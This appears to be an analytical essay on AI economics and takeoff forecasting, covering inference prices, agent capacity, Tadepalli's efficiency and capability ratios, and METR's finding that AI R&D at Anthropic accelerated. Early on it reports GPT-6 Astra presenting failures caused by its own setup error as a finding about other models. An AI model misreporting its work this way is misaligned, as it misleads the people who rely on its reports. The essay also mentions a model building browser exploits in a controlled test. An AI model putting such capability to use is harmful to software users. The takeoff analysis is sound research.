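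Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work help separate the two explanations. The institute gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but on every task the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the standard.

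The failures mostly involved judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the token limit set too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models rather than as a result of its own mistake. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from but still made a chart too cluttered to read easily. Models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis.

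Making basic charts was an exception. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the trial and now partly automates it in its daily work. Nearly all of the delay in automating this task came from the model's quality rather than the organisation. This supports Patel, but Epoch is a small research institute that studies AI, and a bad chart does little harm. A hospital would have needed permission, training and someone to take responsibility for errors.

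The trial also shows a weakness in Patel's reply. The models did worst at open-ended work that depends on judgement and unwritten knowledge of how things are done, and reorganising a workplace is that sort of work. Until that changes, agents will mainly speed up the well-defined parts of adapting, such as converting files and writing software to connect systems. Some delays would remain even with a perfect agent, since it couldn't approve its own use in surgery or accept legal liability for a company's accounts.

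Law and safety checks do little to slow people who ignore them. In a controlled test, Epoch researchers had GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A criminal could use that capability the day it became available, while the companies defending against it still had to test their software updates. Harmful uses of AI may therefore spread sooner than most useful ones.

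### When one step speeds up and the next does not

If AI speeds up only some stages of a job, the others can become the bottleneck, even for enthusiastic users. A scientist who uses AI to come up with hypotheses faster, for example, may just end up with more hypotheses to test.

A short formula gives the limit. If AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the job takes this fraction of its former time:

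(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

Suppose a biologist spends 60 percent of a project's time on reading, planning and writing, and 40 percent in the laboratory. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 46 percent of the original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did the first part instantly and for free, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast as it was originally. The biologist would gain more from a robot that halved the laboratory time than from any further speedup in reading, planning and writing.

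Cheap AI can raise output a great deal in jobs that consist almost entirely of reading and writing, but much less in jobs that depend on experiments, building sites or patients. It also creates demand for the work it cannot yet do. A firm whose AI drafts ten times as many contracts needs more people to check them, at least until it trusts the AI to check them too.

### Two billion agents

If firms did learn to rely on AI, there would have to be enough chips to run it. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents the world's chips could support. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model, such as a coding assistant working through a long task. The estimate has three steps:

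1. Chips for AI need a special kind of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The researchers therefore started from projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027.
2. They worked out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, manufacturers could build with it.
3. They multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run at the same time, which depends heavily on the model.

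The chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. Agents using the most capable models could therefore match the hours of roughly 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and those using DeepSeek could match the hours of roughly 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

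These figures count hours, not useful work. An agent can write far faster than a person, but in Epoch's trial the best models couldn't complete one task in the set to an employee's standard. The figures also assume that all the chips run agents all the time, though developers use many of them to train models and do research. The estimate is best read as an upper limit. On this estimate, a chip shortage probably wouldn't keep cheap models out of ordinary offices, but a shortage of frontier agents is quite possible.

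Li and Bye treat demand as the main uncertainty. If just a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, which would bring it to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand will have to grow even faster than it has, or many of the agents will go unused.

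Duane McMullen, a reader of their article, objected that prices would not stay at current levels. If the same work became 13 times cheaper within a year, the $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion would shrink to between $200 billion and $400 billion. Developers would then have to sell 13 times as much work to earn the same amount.

### How lower prices can raise the total bill

They might well manage it. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because it became worthwhile to use steam for many more things. Total spending is price multiplied by quantity, so it rises if buyers increase their use by a larger factor than the fall in price. Suppose demand grows by *ε* percent for every 1 percent fall in price. If the price falls by a factor of *P*, total spending changes by a factor of

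*P*^(*ε* − 1)

If the price falls 13-fold and *ε* is 0.8, customers use almost 8 times as much AI and spend 40 percent less on it. If *ε* is 1.2, they use almost 22 times as much and spend 67 percent more. A modest difference in how strongly buyers respond to price therefore determines whether the industry's revenue grows or shrinks.

If each check costs $2, a small company might use AI to check only its largest invoices. At 2 cents, it could check every invoice, compare each one with the contract, and repeat both checks every night. Agents have increased AI use in a similar way, because a single request can set off hundreds of steps that each use tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent tasks now make up most of the work that commercial AI systems do for customers, and that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

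Developers' revenue has risen steeply while the price of a given result has fallen. This is consistent with an *ε* above one but doesn't prove it, because the models have also improved, and customers would have bought more of them even if prices had stayed the same.

### Memory and electricity

Rising demand can also interrupt the fall in prices. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Capacity to run agents did grow 4.6-fold in a year, but memory limits how many agents each chip can run. The chip has to hold the model's parameters and the text each agent is working on, and an agent in the middle of a long task needs a lot of memory. Doubling a chip's speed does not double the number of agents it can run if its memory is already full.

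To expand supply, the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But ordinary customers may not get all of the new capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold and Anthropic's probably faster still. If that continues, the two companies will hold a growing share of the chips, which they can use for their own research as well as for customers.

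New chips also can't be used until they are installed in a data centre with a power supply. *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency, projects that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. It also warns that limits on electricity grids could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. So even if memory makers meet the forecast for 2027, a shortage of electricity could delay some of the agents it allows for.

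## Can cheap inference itself set off a takeoff?

Cheaper inference lets a business get more office work done, and an AI developer can also put the savings into AI research. If better software lets each chip do twice as much work, the developer can run twice as many automated researchers on its existing chips, which could help start a takeoff.

The relevant saving here is in computation rather than price. A developer that cuts its profit margin makes AI cheaper for its customers, but it can't run any more AI researchers on its own chips.

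The potential AI workforce is growing very quickly, though a larger workforce helps only with the tasks it can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research effort worldwide is growing by less than 5 percent a year, and argues that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

### More researchers or better ones

Economists who model takeoffs have usually described research effort with a single number, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he splits AI progress into efficiency and capability.

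Capability (*α*) is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency (*ν*) is the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. Tadepalli counts better quality as efficiency, so an AI that starts writing better code with the same amount of computation has become more efficient, not more capable.

His model works like this:

1. A developer has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running automated ones. The chips supply as much labour as *X* human researchers, and *X* rises in proportion to efficiency.
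2. People can do every research task, but AI can do only a share *α* of them. The developer divides both kinds of labour among the tasks to get as much research done as possible.
3. The tasks depend on one another, so too little work on one holds back the rest. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If *σ* is zero, it can't make up for it at all.
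4. The resulting research output, *R*, improves AI technology, *A*.
5. Better technology raises both capability and efficiency, which raises research output again.

The fourth step follows this equation:

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

The left side is the speed of progress, and *δ* is a constant. If researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, *λ* is below one. The last term, with *β*, represents how progress gets harder as technology advances, because researchers find the easy ideas first. For example, developers have already improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, and they can't make that gain again.

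The table shows how research output depends on both kinds of progress when *σ* is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. An output of 1 is what the human researchers could produce without AI.

| Labour supplied by AI | Output if AI can do 50% of tasks | Output if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human labour | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times the human labour | 5.5 | 68 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it ten times more efficient raises output from 4.3 to 5.5. Even unlimited AI labour would raise it only to 5.9, because people still have to do the other half. Improving capability alone also has a limited effect. With ten units of AI labour and one of human labour, output can't exceed 11 even if AI can do everything, because giving AI more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly. In this model, a self-sustaining takeoff therefore requires both cheaper inference and progress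 in capability.

### Two ratios

Each kind of progress has to be fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli tests this with two ratios, one for efficiency and one for capability, and a software intelligence explosion requires both to be above one:

*r*_E = *g*_ν / *g*_R

*r*_C = (*k* × *s* × *g*_h) / ((1 − *σ*) × *g*_R)

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year. The *k* here is unrelated to the one in Yudkowsky's reactor.

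| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*_ν | Yearly growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold) | 0.42–2.02 |
| *g*_R | Yearly growth in research labour | 0.86 (2.4-fold) | 0.64–1.15 |
| *g*_h | Yearly growth in the time horizon of the best models | 1.93 (6.9-fold) | 1.57–2.36 |
| *s* | Share of that growth due to better software, not more training computation | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
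| *k* | How quickly the remaining human work shrinks as the time horizon grows | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| *σ* | Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency ratio is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. AI's efficiency must at least double to supply the labour for the next doubling without slowing down, so it only just passes the test.

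Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Epoch AI has listed over sixty and rated, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a developer's research AI performs. Anthropic sorted its own research work into 378 categories to do this, but it published only combined shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the categories.

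He instead uses time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The share of working hours that researchers spend on longer tasks is then the share that only people can do. From records of how long tasks take people, he estimates that this share falls by about 60 percent with each doubling of the time horizon. This corresponds to a *k* of 1.31, because 2^(−1.31) is about 0.40.

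Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives the *g*_h of 1.93. More than half of that growth came from larger training runs, so he counts only the software share, 0.458 before rounding:

*r*_C = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

The 0.39 is 1 − *σ*. The ratio rises with *σ* because human-only tasks limit research less when other work can partly substitute for them. At the baseline, each doubling of research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. That reduction raises the ceiling on research output 11-fold, but actual output approaches the ceiling only if AI labour grows too.

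### Why 49 percent is not a probability

To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from ranges like those in the table. Both ratios were above one in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability ratio in 37 percent, only the efficiency ratio in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws.

He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would give a different share. The data also describe past AI development and don't all cover the same years. The figures for research labour mostly start in late 2022, for instance, while the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

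Efficiency growth matters most. Tadepalli calculates that learning its exact value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

His baseline of 0.92 is a weighted average of four widely differing estimates. Half the weight goes to the roughly 3-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of open-weight models. That estimate alone would give an *r*_E of 1.36. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computation, and would give an *r*_E of about 0.1.

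The 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices is too broad a measure for estimating *r*_E. It includes the effects of thinner profit margins and cheaper chips, but the model holds the stock of chips fixed. It also includes savings that developers achieved with extra training computation, for example through distillation. Using this figure would give an *r*_E of about 3 and make an explosion look nearly certain.

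Little data supports the capability ratio's seemingly comfortable margin. Tadepalli estimated *k* from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour lowers *k* to 0.52 and *r*_C to about 1.4. No task in his sample took people longer than 18.5 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had already found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, so his estimate now depends on extrapolating to tasks longer than any in the data. There is also no direct estimate of *σ*, which he took from an economic model of AI automation.

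The model also assumes that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do. In practice, new capabilities are usually expensive at first. A developer whose AI has just learned to carry out month-long projects might be able to run only a few copies on such projects, even though it can run millions of copies to write short programs.

Other omissions might make the model too pessimistic. The model assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens if AI research becomes fully automated. It also doesn't separately account for an AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, which some forecasts treat as a major cause of takeoff.

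### How fast an explosion would be

Earlier studies mostly used a single ratio, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research. In "Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?" (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI could already do all of the research, so capability was no longer a limit, and put the ratio between 1 and 4. Tadepalli compares his efficiency ratio with theirs and with several other estimates. Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their estimate on progress in image recognition, Ege Erdil and colleagues on chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on both language models and image recognition.

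With a ratio just above one, progress keeps speeding up, but perhaps very slowly. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips never changes, and no researcher duplicates another's work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The last column of the table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, would take if the first took one year.

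| Estimate | Central ratio | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 years |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 6 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3½ years |

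With a ratio of exactly one, the ten doublings would take ten years. Tadepalli's baseline is therefore technically an explosion, but over the first decade it would look much like steady progress. Under the language-model estimate, each doubling would take 28 percent less time than the last, so the change would be far more sudden.

The starting speed also matters, because a burst of progress that starts fast enough can be very large without being self-sustaining. If AI labour were so plentiful at the outset that the first doubling took a month, every time in the last column would be a twelfth as long. Even the chess estimate would then produce a thousandfold gain in less than two years, although progress would slow throughout.

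### Experiments need chips too

Researchers usually test an idea by training an AI model with it and checking whether the model does better. The chips in Tadepalli's model only run automated researchers, not these experiments. He acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be one of the biggest obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. A developer with cheap inference but few spare chips might just accumulate untested ideas.

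Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace research computation in "Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?" (2025). The results, which Tadepalli reports, depend on how they measured computation. When they counted all the computation that developers use for research, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, high enough for extra researchers to make up for scarce chips. When they looked instead at experiments on the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, a million automated researchers with enough chips for ten large experiments a month would learn no more than a small team with the same chips.

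Which result applies depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with computation, so a small test would have understated its value. If most important ideas are like that, automated researchers can't replace large experiments with many small ones.

Counting experiments also changes the efficiency ratio, *r*_E. Ho and Whitfill calculated how fast research inputs grew, *g*_R, when computation is counted alongside staff. Spending on computation grew 3.7-fold a year, faster than staff numbers, so *g*_R rises from 0.86 to about 1.15, which Tadepalli uses as the upper end of his range. With efficiency growth unchanged, *r*_E falls to 0.8, because the same past progress required more inputs. That change alone rules out an explosion in his model.

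Cheap inference can relieve the shortage of chips for experiments, but only up to a point. Suppose a developer uses half of its research chips to run agents and half for experiments. If inference becomes ten times more efficient, the same agents need only 5 percent of the chips. That leaves 95 percent for experiments, so the developer can run nearly twice as many. Another tenfold improvement would increase the number of experiments by less than 5 percent.

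Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a middle position, in which the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

Labour and computation can partly replace each other here, but with diminishing returns. If computation stays the same, a developer would need about 3.5 times as much research labour to double the speed of research, and 13 times as much would make research about 4 times as fast.

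### What AI already does for its developers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a developer using AI for its own research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude also does well at narrow optimisation. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Speeding up training code is close to the work that makes AI cheaper, though savings on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

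In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible performance. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap in 800 hours of agent time, using $18,000 of computation. That is $22.50 an hour, slightly more than the bookkeeper's wage but very little for a research project. AI can therefore be cheap enough for AI research while still too expensive for routine office work.

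However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. The company also says that Claude remains much worse than people at choosing goals. There are signs of improvement. Anthropic took 129 points where its researchers had made an unproductive turn and had models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model in April 2026. But the test covered only cases in which the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

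Independent tests also find that AI can't yet run the whole process. Epoch AI built a benchmark called InnovationEval to test whether the best models could automate AI research, and Stewart summarises the answer in October 2026 as "not yet". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the best agents do poorly on open-ended questions, but doesn't settle whether this will hold back progress. Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

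Developers are spending more on the agents, so they evidently find them useful. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments, so it presumably expects the agents to be worth more than those uses. We can't tell from the spending how much faster its research has become.

### From more code to faster research

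Anthropic's engineers each added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated what this means for research. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding and now produce *M* times as much code, their overall output rises by a factor of

*M*^*β*

This *β* is different from the one in Tadepalli's model. If researchers spend half of their time on coding, they would get the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up research as a whole by only about 1.8 times, because the researchers still have to share the same chips.

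The estimate depends on whether the new code is as useful as the old. In an earlier trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same job when they could use AI. Correcting for this would lower the gain in researchers' output to about 2. People may also be writing programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. But Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code, so the true gain could be higher. He settled on about 2.5.

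Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic considers that estimate somewhat too high. Such answers call for caution because, as Kwa notes, when METR timed experienced programmers in 2025, AI slowed them down by about 20 percent, although they thought it had sped them up by about as much.

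### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from an investigation of Anthropic by METR. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying the company's data on its models, computation and staff. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.)

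The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less likely.

METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside researchers can't settle the matter by trusting METR's reading of it.

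METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, but the computation Anthropic uses for experiments could still explain part of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas. After accounting for these extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

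In Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and computation for research makes research three times as fast. Labour accounts for only 55 percent of that gain in logarithmic terms, and the extra chips account for the rest. Tadepalli's argument implies that more of the acceleration would disappear if Anthropic couldn't get more chips, but it doesn't make the acceleration any smaller.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same doubling and infers a very large effect on researchers. Her reasoning has three steps:

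1. Overall progress comes from better software and more training computation. If only software sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps 2- to 3-fold.
2. Better software comes from experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increased, labour must have grown by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the gain in researchers' labour today at about 10-fold.

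She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that some Anthropic staff informally report. But the second step assumes that computation for experiments didn't speed up too, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips, a much smaller gain in labour would explain the same doubling.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall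 rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A doubling is less than a capability takeoff, in which progress becomes several times faster. It also isn't evidence of a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic's staff and stock of chips were growing throughout. To tell whether the process could sustain itself, researchers would need to know how fast the models would have improved with the same staff and chips.

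METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance and hard to rule out. A one-time jump in the pace of research and the start of a self-sustaining loop could look the same in the first year of data.

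## Which is likely to come first?

Nobody knows when a takeoff will begin or when a capability that is still expensive will become cheap, but a hypothetical example shows how much the best AI improves while an older capability gets cheaper.

### A thousand-dollar task

Suppose AI has just become able to do a task for $1,000, and most of the firms with that task would buy the service at $1. If the price falls by a factor of *F* every year, it takes this many years to fall by a factor of *G* in total:

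ln(*G*) / ln(*F*)

A thousandfold drop takes about 2.7 years (ln 1000 / ln 13) at the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Emberson found, and 4.3 years at 5-fold, the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

Meanwhile, the best models become able to do longer tasks. Their time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 doublings a year. The table shows how many more times they would double during the wait if that rate continued.

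| Fall in price needed | Wait at 13-fold a year | Doublings meanwhile | Wait at 5-fold a year | Doublings meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 2.5 | 1.4 years | 4 |
| 100-fold | 1.8 years | 5 | 2.9 years | 8 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 7.5 | 4.3 years | 12 |
| 10,000-fold | 3.6 years | 10 | 5.7 years | 16 |

Seven and a half doublings make the time horizon about 180 times as long. If the $1,000 task takes a skilled person 16 hours, then by the time it costs $1, the best AI would be managing tasks that take a person almost a year and a half of full-time work. After twelve doublings, those tasks would take more than thirty years. Nobody has test tasks anywhere near that long, so the thirty-year figure shows little more than that the best AI would be far ahead.

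Assuming that costs fall at a steady rate is a simplification. If the yearly fall starts at 75-fold and slows gradually to 4.7-fold over two years, as in Roodman and Emberson's data, a thousandfold drop still takes about 2.7 years, but a tenfold drop takes seven months instead of eleven. These figures come from exam questions and games. There is much less evidence on long agent tasks, so the 5-fold columns may be the safer guide for them.

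The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 38 points in the 2.7 years it would take for the $1,000 task to cost $1. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, a difference of 36 points. So by the time the task cost $1, the ability to do it would be about as far behind the best AI as GPT-4 was in mid-2026.

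### How reliable is the capability trend?

The 131-day doubling time is uncertain. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. At 210 days, the time horizon would double fewer than five times in 2.7 years instead of 7.5.

Measuring the newest models has also become harder. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for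 November's public models.

Cotra's own forecasts show how easily people can underestimate the trend. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, somewhat above what the long-run trend implied, but by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

The opposite complaint is that long time horizons on tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 1.8 years of progress at the recent pace. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

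If Naam is right, the best AI would improve less at real work during the wait than the table suggests. That doesn't necessarily make AI more likely to become cheap before its capabilities take off. Companies would also have to wait longer for AI good enough to be worth buying at any price, and Naam's data don't show whether the price of that AI would fall faster in the meantime.

### What would be cheap when a takeoff began

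Small models help show how far cheap AI trails the best. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano scored 141 in August 2025, about eight months after a larger model first passed that score. GPT-5.4 Nano was eleven months behind when OpenAI released it in March 2026. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest-scoring of the three GPT-5.6 models, almost exactly matched the record from February.

Lags of five to eleven months are much shorter than the 2.7 years in the example, partly because few benchmark questions ever cost close to $1,000, so their prices didn't have as far to fall. A small model that matches a large one on the index may also do worse at long, unfamiliar work.

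Whenever a takeoff begins, some capabilities will be too new to have become cheap. If it begins at the end of 2027 and capabilities take 2.7 years to become cheap, only tasks that AI could do by about April 2025 will be cheap in time. If they take 0.9 years, the cutoff moves to early 2027. Older capabilities, such as drafting routine bookkeeping entries, are already cheap. Anything that AI first manages in late 2027 almost certainly won't be cheap before the takeoff, unless it is inexpensive from the start.

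The distinction matters most for AI research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about automating AI research, defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the job of the best human researcher, faster and "cheaply enough to run lots of copies". So a takeoff driven by such systems can't begin until they are cheap for their developer.

AI could be cheap for its developer without being cheap for anyone else, and the developer might not sell access at all. Capabilities would then take off before AI became cheap for others to deploy, even though the developer considered it cheap.

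### Why a price trend cannot date a takeoff

An experience curve tracks the cost of an existing product. A forecaster predicts when the product will be cheap by extending the curve to a price that buyers would pay. The curve and that price are both in dollars, and the forecaster can ask buyers what they would pay. The forecast may still be wrong by years, but everyone can agree on what would count as a correct forecast.

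No particular price would signal a takeoff, because the point at which AI research becomes self-sustaining depends on how much each round of research contributes to the next and on which tasks still need people. Similarly, even if the price of graphite had fallen for decades, the builders of the Chicago reactor couldn't have used it to predict when *k* would exceed one.

Time horizons have the same problem, although they look like a better basis for a forecast. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, used them to predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much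 the trend will steepen as developers use more computation and better software. So the 7.5 doublings in the example show how much the best AI's time horizon would grow, but not whether a takeoff would happen during that growth.

The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the forecaster estimates how long that gain takes to double. That speedup is closer to what drives a takeoff than the price of an exam answer, but the forecaster still has to decide how large a speedup would amount to full automation.

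### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Many forecasters brought their dates forward because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made one of the largest changes. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

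The table gives the date each forecasting method implies for a superhuman AI researcher. "Research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
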